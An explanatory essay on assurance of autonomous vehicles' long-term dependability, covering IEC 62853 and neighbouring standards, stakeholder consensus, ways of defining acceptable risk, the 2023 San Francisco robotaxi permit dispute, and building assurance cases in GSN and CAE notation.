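# Assurance frameworks for the long-term dependability of autonomous systems

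## What long-term dependability requires, and the standards that describe it

Dependability is a system's ability to perform as and when required. It includes availability (the system is ready when someone needs it), reliability (it keeps working without interruption) and maintainability (people can keep it in good order and restore it after a fault). An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a delivery robot, must perform for years with nobody at the controls. An assurance framework sets out what the system's makers and operators must claim about it, how they must argue for those claims and what evidence they must produce, so that regulators, customers and passers-by have grounds to trust the system.

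Dependability overlaps with safety, but a system can be safe without being dependable. For example, a van that never leaves its depot is safe but delivers nothing. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) describe a vehicle that develops a critical fault and stops on the shoulder of the road. Stopping is usually enough for safety at the vehicle level, but the passengers still have to get where they were going, the stopped vehicle can cause a second accident, and somebody has to send a replacement, recover the first vehicle and tell everyone concerned what has happened. They therefore recommend starting with the requirements of the whole service, then working down to the vehicle and its parts.

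### Why approval at release says little about year five

A hypothetical parcel company runs 200 driverless delivery vans, each driving 50,000 miles a year, so the fleet covers 10 million miles a year. A fault that causes a problem once in a million miles on average will do so about ten times a year. If problems occur independently and at a steady rate, a fault that causes one every 10 million miles on average has a 37% chance of causing none in the first year.

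Now suppose the developer of the driving software releases a new version every month. Each version drives about 830,000 miles before the next one replaces it, and the rarer fault has only an 8% chance of appearing in that time. The fleet's total mileage grows every day, but most of it comes from versions that no longer run on any van.

Approval at release rests on evidence about one version of the system in that year's surroundings. By year five, the developer has retrained the machine-learning models many times, the city has moved its bus lanes, and the company has perhaps won a supermarket contract that sends the vans out at night. In *開放系総合信頼性の標準化* ("Standardising open systems dependability"), Kinoshita, Takeyama and colleagues (2019) list similar changes from their experience of information systems: a surge in customers alters how people use a system, a legislature passes a new law, operators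 gain or lose skill, and the network's behaviour changes from month to month.

Some of the changes happen without the developer's knowledge. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that suppliers update machine-learning components with effects unknown to the people who built the vehicle around them. The standards literature calls such a component a black box, meaning that its users neither know how it works inside nor control what it does. For example, a camera maker that improves its image processing may change the input on which the driving software depends.

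No single party can understand the whole system. The parcel company knows its routes and customers but does not understand the neural network. The developer knows how the network was made but cannot fully explain how it works. The camera maker may not know that its product is in a van. Even a complete description would not be enough, because, as Kinoshita and colleagues observe, a manager, an accountant and an engineer will describe the same system in different words and have different parts of it in mind.

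Bloomfield and colleagues use "OK in future" for the claim that a deployed system will continue to perform as required. They hold that this claim is about the system's life cycle rather than the system itself. Tests of an autonomous van at release cannot support such a claim about year five, because the version that will be running then does not exist yet. The evidence has to cover who monitors the van, who has the authority to stop it, who compensates an injured cyclist, and how lessons from one failure reach the next version.

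This may seem too easy on the manufacturer, since a company with excellent procedures can still put a bad van on the road. Kinoshita and colleagues partly accept that objection. They argue that any guarantee that a system has the required properties is incomplete and will normally break down sooner or later, so trust should ultimately rest on someone being accountable for the breakdown. They assume that every effort has gone into making the original guarantee as complete as possible. On that reading, tests before release remain as important as ever, but they support a claim about the system's present state, and separate support is needed for any claim about its future.

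### The terms, and the four activities

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical and electronic technology, has a standard for this problem, *Open systems dependability* (IEC 62853, 2018). It takes its definition of dependability, "ability to perform as and when required", from the IEC's general vocabulary and builds several further terms on it.

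An open system is one "whose boundaries, functions and structure change over time" and which people recognise and describe differently depending on their point of view. The term is unrelated to open source. IEC notes that every substantial system has both open and conventional aspects, and uses the term only when the open ones matter to the discussion. An engineer estimating how often a van's brakes may fail can treat the van as a conventional system, but the same engineer is dealing with an open system when asked whether the delivery service will still work after a change of camera supplier.

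Open systems dependability is the ability to cope with changes in a system's purpose, surroundings and actual performance, while someone remains accountable for it at all times, so that it provides the services people expect when they need them. The familiar attributes of dependability keep their meaning, but the definition adds the accommodation of change and the duty to answer for the system. The IEC also warns that keeping to the letter of explicit agreements is not sufficient, because no agreement can describe an open system completely. Stakeholders (anyone with a right, share, claim or interest in the system, including regulators and the people it puts at risk) need enough common understanding to act sensibly in situations the agreement does not cover.

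ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the international standard on life cycle processes, defines the life cycle as the evolution of a system "from conception through retirement". For a van fleet, this includes the first sketch, the purchase of parts, daily operation, repair, every update and the scrapping of the last van. The 2015 edition divides the work into 30 processes, each with a name, a purpose, expected outcomes and a list of activities and tasks.

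IEC 62853 defines a process view as a "collection of processes, activities and tasks" that focuses on one stakeholder concern and cuts across all or parts of the life cycle. For example, people work on agreement among the parties when the company buys the vans, when engineers write requirements, and when the maintenance contract comes up for renewal, so the relevant tasks are spread across many of the 30 processes. A process view gathers these tasks under its own purpose and set of outcomes but adds no new tasks. Kinoshita and colleagues describe it as a virtual process, a different way of showing work already in the life cycle standard.

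An assurance case is a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that supports a top-level claim with arguments, evidence and explicit assumptions. It must also justify the choice of that claim and the method of reasoning. Engineers write assurance cases as prose or draw them in one of several notations. The IEC calls an assurance case a dependability case when its top-level claim concerns dependability. A case claiming that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment is usually called a safety case.

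IEC 62853 has four process views, here called the four activities:

- Consensus building establishes and maintains a common understanding of the system, and explicit agreements about it, among everyone with a stake in it.
- Accountability achievement settles in advance what follows when someone fails to keep an agreement, including who must provide a remedy.
- Failure response keeps the service going as far as possible when a failure occurs or threatens, limits the damage, and finds the cause so that the failure does not recur.
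- Change accommodation keeps the system fit for its purpose when its requirements, surroundings or objectives change.

Each of them relies on the other three.

### From DEOS to TIGARS

The idea comes from DEOS, a Japanese research programme led by Mario Tokoro, the founder of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, and funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency. DEOS Project expands the acronym as both "Dependable Embedded Operating System" and "Dependability Engineering for Open Systems", which reflects the work's shift from a piece of software towards a theory of how to look after software. Earlier research on dependability had concentrated on accidental and deliberate faults. DEOS Project's *Background and Objectives of DEOS* turned to failures that come from incomplete knowledge and uncertainty: systems too large to understand, black-box parts, old code, and users, rules and business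 aims that keep changing. It proposed a process with two loops, one for responding to failures and one for accommodating change.

Both loops became part of an industry standard in 2013, when The Open Group, a consortium that publishes information technology standards, released Dependability through Assuredness (O-DA). According to Help Net Security's *Dependability through Assuredness Standard released*, organisations designing a system's architecture under the standard should model dependencies, build assurance cases and agree on accountability for actual or potential failures. Tokoro, whose project contributed to the standard, said it was needed because systems have so many moving parts that it is hard to tell who is accountable when one fails.

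An IEC standard took longer. Kinoshita, who led the drafting, and colleagues recount that in 2010 even the phrase "open systems dependability" had not been settled. They submitted a proposal in the summer of 2012, and the IEC's dependability committee approved it early in 2013. The standard came out on 13 June 2018, more than two years behind the IEC's normal schedule.

Committee members raised three objections. Some feared that the new concept would drift away from what the committee meant by dependability, so the drafters got a paragraph on open systems added to the parent standard, IEC 60300-1, and presented their own text as an elaboration of it. Others disliked tying the document to one particular description of life cycle processes, but dropped their objection once Australia and the United Kingdom backed the choice.

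The third objection still stands, because IEC 62853 offers no quantitative criteria of the kind that failure analysis and statistics supply. Kinoshita and colleagues reply that there is no known way to calculate many properties of such systems, and that a qualitative method that works is better than none. They concede that not everyone accepts this. The reply is fair, but it leaves a gap for the parcel company, which can use the standard to help decide who must investigate a collision but not how many collisions in 10 million miles are too many.

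Standards normally follow practice. Firms try competing methods, and a committee writes down what works. IEC 62853 was deliberately written ahead of practice, out of concern that without a shared framework, arguments about responsibility would become extreme, either imposing unlimited liability on developers or leaving users entirely on their own.

TIGARS, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019 and issued its reports early in 2020, applied IEC 62853 to autonomous vehicles. The project's partners were the British assurance firm Adelard; City, University of London; Nagoya University; Kanagawa University; and the Japanese company Witz. One of its teams checked the design of an imaginary driverless parcel service against the failure response part of the standard. The team started with ten specifications, such as "the vehicle transports the package to the destination", and added more than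 twenty. Several requirements stayed open because they either needed a more detailed hazard analysis or could be checked only in real operation.

Bloomfield and colleagues report that IEC 62853 has an enormous number of detailed requirements. They say a company that already organises its work by ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 can apply them fairly easily, but the car industry could not do so at the time. The exercise is good evidence that the standard exposes gaps in a design on paper. It did not involve a real fleet, so it provides no evidence about one after years of operation.

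### The neighbouring standards

Most companies that build driverless vehicles will meet other standards before IEC 62853. Its parent, IEC 60300-1, is written for managers who may know little about dependability. IEC TC 56, the committee responsible for both, describes IEC 60300-1 as the head document of a series. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 supplies the general theory of assurance cases. The second part of *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes the four parts of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, one of which covers integrity levels, or grades of how much assurance a part of a system needs. A new edition of the standard's first part, *Systems and software engineering*, has reached its final draft.

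Car industry standards divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor cable. The draft of one part of its next edition, ISO's *Road vehicles*, expressly excludes the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems, which is how well they work when nothing has failed. This exclusion matters for self-driving vehicles because low sun can blind a camera that is working as its maker intended. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, which arise without a malfunction. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, consider neither standard sufficient for artificial intelligence. ISO/PAS 8800 fills the gap with a life cycle for AI components that includes checks on training data and monitoring in use.

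ISO/TS 5083 combines these elements for vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 of the industry's automation scale. A person must take over from a Level 3 system when prompted, while a Level 4 system needs no human help within stated conditions. Ward, in *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, calls it the first international engineering standard dedicated to the safety of automated driving systems, though Ward's company helped to write it. UL 4600 is an earlier American standard. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that no human supervises the driving and sets out how to build and evaluate the safety argument. The third edition added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

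| Standard | Edition in force, late 2026 | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60300-1 | 2024 | How to manage dependability in an organisation |
| IEC 62853 | First edition, 2018 | Four process views for systems that keep changing |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 | Four parts, each with its own edition | Vocabulary and structure of assurance cases, integrity levels, assurance across the life cycle |
| ISO 26262 | 2018; next edition in draft | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems |
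| ISO 21448 | 2022; second edition in preparation | Hazards from inadequate specification or performance, without any malfunction |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Building and evaluating a safety case for vehicles without human supervision |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Overall safety framework for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Safety life cycle for AI components in road vehicles |

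Several of these standards will soon change. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 of ISO 26262, which covers change management among other topics. The current edition of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) has been up for revision since October 2025. A company that certifies its vans against today's editions can expect some of those editions to lapse during the vans' working lives, so the standards belong on the list of things that change. Vehicles also need legal approval, and the United Nations adopted rules for approving automated driving in June 2026.

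### Revision and adoption of IEC 62853

The IEC gives each standard a stability date, and the committee leaves the text unchanged until then. In October 2019 IEC TC 56 put the date for IEC 62853, *Open systems dependability* (2018), at 2024; the IEC's catalogue page now gives 2027. No revision is under way, as the committee's list of standards in August 2026 marked other documents as "in progress" but not this one. When the date arrives, the committee must reconfirm, amend, replace or withdraw the standard.

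Work on standards for open systems continues slowly. *IEC Standards Technical Committee (TC) 56 Dependability*, a report by the British Safety and Reliability Society (SARS) on the committee's December 2024 meeting, lists further standards for open systems among the committee's strategic objectives. One candidate, on risk analysis of open systems, was on the agenda in 2019, and IEC TC 56 was still preparing to propose it formally in November 2023. The existing text is out of date in at least one place, because it refers by date to the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, which a new edition superseded in 2023.

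Standards bodies have adopted the text widely, but that does not mean companies use it. The European standards body CENELEC approved it in July 2018, and CENELEC's *Open systems dependability* (2018) requires its members to make the text a national standard without alteration, so adoption in Europe is close to automatic. Japan followed in September 2020 with JSA's *ディペンダビリティ マネジメント* (2020) ("Dependability management"), which leaves the technical content unchanged.

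There is much less evidence of use. The IEC does not certify conformity itself, so it has no register of companies that comply. TIGARS is the fullest published application of IEC 62853 to road vehicles, but it was not independent, because Kinoshita and Takeyama, who helped to draft the standard, also wrote the project's chapter on open systems. In that chapter they call for examples, tools and a version for the automotive sector, which suggests that these were missing in 2020.

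Access is a further obstacle, because only the opening of IEC 62853 is free to read. It contains the definitions, the account of what makes a system open, and the general aims. The IEC sells the rest, including the clause on conformance, the outcomes and tasks of the four activities, and the template for a dependability case. A cyclist who shares the road with the parcel company's vans is a stakeholder under the free definitions, but would have to buy the standard to find out what the company owes a stakeholder.

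## Agreeing what the system must do, and recording the agreement

A system can perform "as and when required" only if people have agreed on what they require of it. In IEC 62853, consensus building establishes this agreement and keeps it up to date as the system changes.

The parcel company would start by listing its stakeholders. IEC gives users, developers, suppliers, maintainers and regulators as examples, and notes that stakeholders' interests may conflict with one another or with the system. A complete list would therefore include people who would rather not have the vans. Besides customers and the camera maker, it would name cyclists, the fire service, and residents of the streets where the vans wait between jobs.

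These people then need a frame of reference, which IEC defines as a set of conventions for writing, interpreting and using the documents that describe the system. Without one, they will use the same words differently. An engineer may call a van safe once it has stopped, while a fire officer may call it unsafe because it has stopped across the station entrance. If both agree that "obstruction" means any stop that makes an emergency vehicle wait or change its route, they can at least count the same events.

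Within that frame the parties write explicit agreements. For the vans, these would cover at least:

- the purpose, such as delivering parcels between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m.;
- the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the developer designed the vans;
- the risk that the parties will accept, and how they will measure it;
- the assumptions behind all of this, for example that cyclists on the ring road have their own lane.

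Requirements often change while people are discussing them. Matsuno and Yamamoto (2012) describe a cycle in which developers collect requirements from each stakeholder, the stakeholders agree on them, and the operator checks them in service, with revisions along the way. The DEOS Project's glossary distinguishes requirements that engineers have built into a system from those in ordinary operation. This distinction is useful to the fire service, which may have asked for a way to move a stopped van and received one that the operator never switched on.

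The last step is to schedule a review. IEC calls the common understanding and the agreements a "provisional snapshot" that needs continuous updating. The parcel company could hold a review every six months and list events that would trigger an earlier one, such as a new district, a new camera supplier or a serious collision.

### What counts as consensus

IEC takes its definition of consensus from an older guide to standards work. Consensus is general agreement, marked by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group concerned. Those seeking it must also try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Agreement need not be unanimous, so there can be consensus even if a resident dislikes the look of the vans, but not if the fire service still objects to blocked streets after months of talks.

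The definition leaves room for argument about which interests are important and which issues are substantial. It also has no rule for continued opposition, so someone with authority has to decide whether to go ahead without consensus.

Even a real consensus does not cover everything. Suppose the parcel company and the fire service agree that vans will give way to any vehicle with flashing lights, and a van then drives over a fire hose lying in the road. This complies with the agreement but hinders the firefighters. IEC warns against relying on the letter of an agreement because of cases like this. If the company understands that the rule was meant to keep vans out of the way of emergency work, it will recall them from that street without waiting for an amendment. IEC also advises identifying the key functions and planning for their loss, because unforeseen causes cannot be prevented.

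### Ways of stating "safe enough"

The agreement on acceptable risk is usually the hardest to write. Regulators and engineers have four common ways of stating it.

Absence of unreasonable risk is the broadest safety criterion. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), both the UN's Regulation 157 and the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on automated vehicles are based on it. Both use human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk, but only the EU regulation ties the criteria to the system's own operational design domain (ODD). The review also finds it unclear how a developer should deal with concerns that do not appear in net accident statistics.

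A second approach is to compare the system with a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the UN draft of January 2026 required a system to perform at least as well as such a driver and to meet the broader requirement of being free from unreasonable risk.

A positive risk balance is judged on total risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines it as a lower risk of injury and death than with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a human. The paper also describes GAMAB, a French principle that uses existing systems as the benchmark. Under GAMAB, the parcel company's next generation of vans would have to be at least as safe as the current one, so the standard would rise over time.

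Finally, a company can commit to making risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adopting further safety measures until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. Each approach calls for different evidence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) pairs a positive risk balance with an analysis of how much the system reduces risk, and it pairs ALARP with a study of whether further measures are feasible.

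To estimate the total risk, an analyst takes each situation within the ODD and multiplies three quantities: how often the vehicle meets the situation, the probability that it ends in a crash, and the harm such a crash does. The analyst then adds up the results:

Risk = Σ (exposure × crash probability × harm)

If the parcel company's vans meet cyclists at junctions two million times a year, and a cyclist is injured in 3.5 of every million encounters, junctions account for seven injuries a year.

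Suppose human-driven vans covering the same 10 million miles would injure 20 people a year, four of them cyclists. The driverless vans injure 12 people, but seven are cyclists, all hit when a van turned across their path. Investigators conclude that an attentive driver would have waited. An extra side sensor would prevent four of the seven collisions and cost $500 a van, or $100,000 for the fleet.

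| Way of stating "safe enough" | What the vans must achieve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No risk that the regulator judges unreasonable | Open until the regulator decides whether seven injured cyclists are too many |
| Competent and careful human driver | Avoid the collisions that such a driver would avoid | Fail |
| Positive risk balance | Injure fewer people than human-driven vans | Pass, 12 against 20 |
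| ALARP | Adopt every safety measure worth its cost | Fail until the company fits the sensor |

Conversely, if no such sensor existed and no other measure would reduce the risk at a reasonable cost, the vans would pass ALARP while still injuring seven cyclists a year.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes both "global" criteria for the whole operation and "scenario-based" criteria for particular situations. Scenario-based criteria would catch the problem with cyclists, but a limit for a small group is harder to check. If the vans were no more dangerous to cyclists than human drivers are, chance alone would produce seven or more injured cyclists in about one year in nine. Three years at the same rate would bring 21 injuries against an expected 12, and chance would produce that many only about 1% of the time. By then the developer would have replaced the software 36 times. The company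 therefore needs earlier evidence than injury statistics, such as how closely the vans pass cyclists when they turn.

### Recording the reasons as well as the result

The minutes of a meeting may record that everyone accepted a limit of four injured cyclists per 10 million miles, but not why. Three years later, when none of the people who attended still works on the vans, their successors cannot tell what would justify changing the limit.

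The DEOS researchers developed D-Case for this problem. The DEOS Project's *Concept of DEOS* uses the name for both a method of building consensus and the resulting document. The document has the same parts as any assurance case. The stakeholders work through these parts together, so the document records the reasoning that led them to agree. The project also planned a database to store the agreements and how the stakeholders reached them.

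For the vans, the claim might be that they injure no more than four cyclists in 10 million miles. The argument would cover each situation in which vans meet cyclists, with trial and simulation results as evidence. It would list the separate lane on the ring road as an assumption. If the city removes the lane, the company can look up which claims depended on it and go back to the cycling group that accepted them. After a collision, investigators can check whether the van failed to do what was agreed or the agreement relied on a false assumption, which helps them establish the cause and who is accountable.

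The DEOS Project's account describes what the method should do but doesn't measure whether it works. A D-Case also records only the reasoning of the people who took part. If nobody invited the cyclists, the document may be complete and well argued but still record an agreement that should have included them.

### Agreeing on what the vehicle must measure

Engineers need to be able to tell when the vehicle is about to exceed an agreed limit, so they have to agree which quantities it will measure about its own performance. They have to do this early because the choice affects sensors, processors and wiring. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for reaching this agreement, developed in autotech.agil, a German project in which about 40 institutions worked on four prototype vehicles.

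The process has four roles. Safety engineers need indicators that show whether the vehicle meets its safety requirements. Function experts, who build parts such as the pedestrian detector, need indicators that show when their part is failing. System architects need to know where each number comes from and which component will use it. Coordinators run the discussions and keep the common record.

Safety engineers want to know how likely a vehicle is to miss a pedestrian on a crossing, but the vehicle cannot measure this while driving because it cannot detect its own misses. Function experts suggest substitutes, such as the detection software's estimate of uncertainty in its output, together with the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's speed. Working upwards from possible faults, they also add a temperature reading, a flag for a camera blinded by dirt or sunlight, and a regular "heartbeat"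 signal whose absence alerts a backup computer that the main one has failed.

All proposed indicators go into a shared log. Each entry needs a description, a unit and a range of possible values, preferably with a note on its uncertainty, and the coordinators merge duplicates. For each remaining indicator, the architects must define an interface, the agreed route by which one component passes the value to another. They must specify what information it carries, in what data format and how fast, and check whether the hardware has the capacity. If they cannot build the interface, the vehicle will run without that information, so the group discusses the indicator again.

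Schubert and colleagues report that function experts often saw the requests for information as an extra burden, and that explaining who needed each number and why helped, as did workshops with clearly defined roles. The web tool they used was easy to learn but had no formal links between requirements and interfaces, so they could not fully trace each decision to its origin. Their evidence is their own experience on one research project, without a comparison group.

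The process also leaves out thresholds, so the engineers agree to measure a camera's temperature but don't agree on what temperature is too high. All four roles belong to people who build the vehicle. A fire service would probably ask for an indicator that none of them proposed, such as how long a van has been stopped in a traffic lane.

### San Francisco, August 2023

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses rides for hire in the state, voted to let the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise charge fares for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city and its fire department had objected. Both companies already offered such rides for free (CPUC, 2023), so the vote removed the main limit on running the services as a business.

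Much of the disagreement went back to 2020, when the CPUC set the rules for such permits. Cities had asked for the power to approve services on their own streets, but the CPUC refused because it feared "a patchwork of local regulations" (Streetsblog California, 2020). It left the safety of the vehicle and its ODD to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). It required companies to submit a plan for protecting passengers but set no targets for performance on the road.

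San Francisco's transport agencies objected to Waymo's application in January 2023. They wanted the service to grow in steps, with no driverless cars downtown or at peak hours until the companies had shown good results on published measures. Waymo replied that the DMV had already approved its ODD and that the city could use ordinary traffic enforcement. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) lists 38 favourable responses to the application, many from groups representing blind, disabled and older people who hoped to travel more easily. Although the CPUC discussed San Francisco's objections, its staff ruled that they were not a proper protest, because a protest could not reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on policy.

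It postponed the vote twice, in June and July, according to TTNews. Three days before the vote it held a meeting on emergency services, and San Francisco (2023) later set out the figures from it in an application for a rehearing:

- Firefighters had filed 55 written reports of driverless cars interfering with their work, up from 18 in the city's earlier comments. Cars had blocked stations, entered emergency scenes, and touched or nearly touched hoses and crew.
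- The city had logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds on its streets between June 2022 and June 2023, with a sharp rise from March.
- Waymo counted 58 occasions on which it had to send staff to retrieve a car, and said this took 10 minutes on average.

Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said of the cars, "They're not ready for prime time" (Los Angeles Times, 2023). She also said that a fire can double in size in one minute.

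These counts measure different things. The city's figures cover both companies and depend on who happened to report an incident, while Waymo's leave out cars that it managed to move remotely. None of the counts includes the number of miles driven. San Francisco admitted that it could not tell whether Waymo drew fewer complaints than Cruise because it drove better or because it drove less. The figures show that the problem was real and that reports of it were growing. Human drivers also block fire engines, and the figures do not show how the cars compared with them.

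The CPUC approved both permits by three votes to one. It called the incidents concerning, but described the city's reports as "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its findings. It said Waymo's cars had not been in any injury collision in California while running without a safety driver. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against, had asked for a delay until November so that the companies could explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. Mission Local (2023) noted that Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been a lawyer for Cruise until 2021. In the CPUC's announcement of the vote, Reynolds conceded that there was still too little data to compare driverless cars with human drivers.

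There was no consensus by the IEC's definition, because the city government and its fire department were an important part of the interests concerned and their opposition lasted for years. The parties had never agreed on a criterion. The CPUC looked at injuries and the completeness of Waymo's application, while the fire department looked at delays to emergency crews, which the 2020 rules did not limit. The city was right to complain that the companies did not have to report these delays, and its reliance on anecdotes was understandable because nobody was required to collect better evidence.

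In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and the company lost its permits. In November the CPUC refused San Francisco a rehearing over Waymo's permit, and the city went to court. A state appeals court upheld the permit in January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) reports that the judges cited Waymo's good safety record and rejected the city's crash figure as an extrapolation from limited data. The judges also owed considerable deference to the CPUC, whose findings carry a "strong presumption" of correctness, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. Los Angeles also failed when it challenged Waymo's next expansion. In its *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024), the CPUC held that it had already settled the safety policy for the whole state in 2020.

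The state nevertheless adopted several measures like those the city had wanted. Rules the CPUC issued in November 2024 require companies to report cars that get stuck, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. DMV rules announced in April 2026 let local officials keep driverless cars out of emergency areas and let police cite the companies for traffic offences, according to Rodriguez's *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). Another law allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). That is three times Waymo's average retrieval time in 2023, so the penalty will apply only to the worst cases.

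Waymo's expansion to San José drew 23 supportive responses and no protests (CPUC, 2025). CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026) reports that the company won approval for those two cities in August 2026. The lack of protests over San José may mean that people there were content, or that cities had learned how the CPUC treats protests.

### Whether people exposed to a risk have agreed to it

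California requires a robotaxi company to tell passengers that the car has no driver and to let them accept or decline the ride, but the permit rules don't require it to inform other road users, such as a cyclist in the next lane, or get their consent.

Defenders of this arrangement can point out that road risk has never depended on individual consent. The state licenses 17-year-old drivers without asking cyclists, for example. If each person had a veto, no city could run a bus or an ambulance, and people who need the new service would be harmed, such as the blind passengers whose organisations wrote to the CPUC. On this view, people agree through public institutions that hold hearings and answer to courts. Where the new vehicles lower everyone's risk, each person also has a good reason to accept them, even without being asked.

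Critics can answer that a cyclist who keeps riding to work has not accepted anything, since the only way to refuse is to stop using the street. Approval by a public body can substitute for consent if objections can change the outcome, but San Francisco had no power of approval and its objections failed on procedural grounds. A lower total of injuries also does not help people whose own risk has risen. In the invented case, eight fewer people are injured each year, but three more cyclists are, and the cyclists have received nothing in exchange.

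The cyclists have not agreed to the risk, even though the defenders are right that individual consent is an impossible standard. A public authority has imposed it on them, which it may be entitled to do. The authority's case is much stronger if the cyclists' own risk has not risen, or if they had a real chance to change the terms. IEC's definition of consensus applies to groups, so meeting it does not establish any individual's consent. A cycling organisation can still negotiate a separate limit for cyclists and have its objections recorded. Cyclists who never agreed to the risk also have an especially strong claim to a remedy if a van injures them.

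## Writing the assurance case

If the parcel company and its stakeholders agree that the vans should injure no more than four cyclists in 10 million miles, the assurance case has to give them reason to believe that the vans will stay within that limit. The practice of writing such cases goes back to the Windscale accident of the late 1950s, Britain's most serious nuclear accident. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) describes the accident as instrumental in the government's decision to set up safety regulations that included them.

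A company that only follows a standard ends up with test results, hazard lists and review records. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a report for NASA, standards essentially specify only this evidence, and the main novelty of an assurance case is an explicit argument. For example, if a company has 300 test reports on its autonomous vans, the case has to explain why tests on those roads and in that weather are relevant to the safety of a cyclist on the ring road in November.

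Many companies write the case too late. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two approaches first set out by the safety engineer Tim Kelly. In the older one, which the paper says is still widespread in the car industry, engineers write the case after finishing all the other work. In the newer one, they write a preliminary version after reviewing the requirements, an interim version after the initial design and early tests, and an operational version with complete evidence before the system enters service. Writing late can force engineers to redesign much of the argument, and it tempts them to build the argument around the evidence they already have. If the developer tested the vans only in summer, an engineer who starts from the test reports may never consider low winter sun.

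### From the top claim to a test report

The writer begins with the top claim. "The vans are safe" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim identify the versions of the system and its models, the tasks, the hardware, the operating domain, who has authority over the system, what it must be able to do and how much risk is acceptable.

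The writer next states the context and assumptions. Context defines the terms in the top claim, such as "acceptably safe". Assumptions are claims the case relies on but does not prove. The writer then breaks the top claim into smaller and smaller claims until a test, an analysis or a record can support each one directly.

Engineers usually draw an assurance case in one of two notations. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) traces Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to the University of York in the 1990s. A GSN diagram consists of goals, strategies for breaking them down, solutions (the items of evidence), contexts, assumptions and justifications. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the assurance firm Adelard promotes, has only the three elements in its name. It draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of reasoning, in which a "warrant" explains why the evidence supports the claim.

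The table shows one branch of the vans' case, from the top claim to a test report. It assumes that the company has fitted the extra side sensor.

| Text in the case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Version 5.2 of the van is acceptably safe for delivering parcels in the city from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., within its ODD | Goal | Claim |
| "Acceptably safe" means within the limits the stakeholders agreed, including four injured cyclists per 10 million miles | Context | Argument (concretion) |
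| Cyclists on the ring road have their own lane | Assumption | Claim without support |
| Consider separately each group of people the vans could injure | Strategy | Argument (decomposition) |
| The vans injure no more than four cyclists per 10 million miles | Goal | Sub-claim |
| Consider separately each situation in which a van meets a cyclist | Strategy | Argument (decomposition) |
| Turning vans injure no more than three cyclists per 10 million miles | Goal | Sub-claim |
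| A turning van detects a cyclist alongside it and waits | Goal | Sub-claim |
| Test report TR-114: in 3,000 turns on a closed track, the van waited for a dummy cyclist every time | Solution | Evidence |

CAE limits the kinds of argument a writer may use. Its developers studied real safety cases and found five recurring types, which they call blocks:

- Concretion gives a vague claim a precise meaning, as when "acceptably safe" becomes a set of agreed limits.
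- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as the different places where a van may meet a cyclist.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, such as a dummy in place of a cyclist.
- Calculation or proof derives one value from others, such as yearly injuries from the number of encounters and the risk in each.
- Evidence incorporation ties a claim directly to a piece of evidence, as report TR-114 supports the claim that the van waited in all 3,000 turns.

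Each block also needs a side claim to justify the step. The decomposition by situation works only if the list of situations is complete, and the substitution works only if the dummy looks like a cyclist to the van's cameras and radar. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, say they often omit side claims from an outline but that a real case has to state and justify them. A reviewer with little time for the vans' case would do well to concentrate on the side claims.

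The evidence in this branch is also thin. The vans meet cyclists at junctions two million times a year, so 3,000 successful turns are far too few to support a limit of three injuries. The company would have to add simulations and road records, then judge, perhaps numerically, how much confidence the combined evidence deserves. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking whether the items depend on one another, share a cause of failure or apply to different conditions. For example, if the simulator's programmers modelled its cyclists on the dummy, the simulation and the track test may agree only because they share a mistake.

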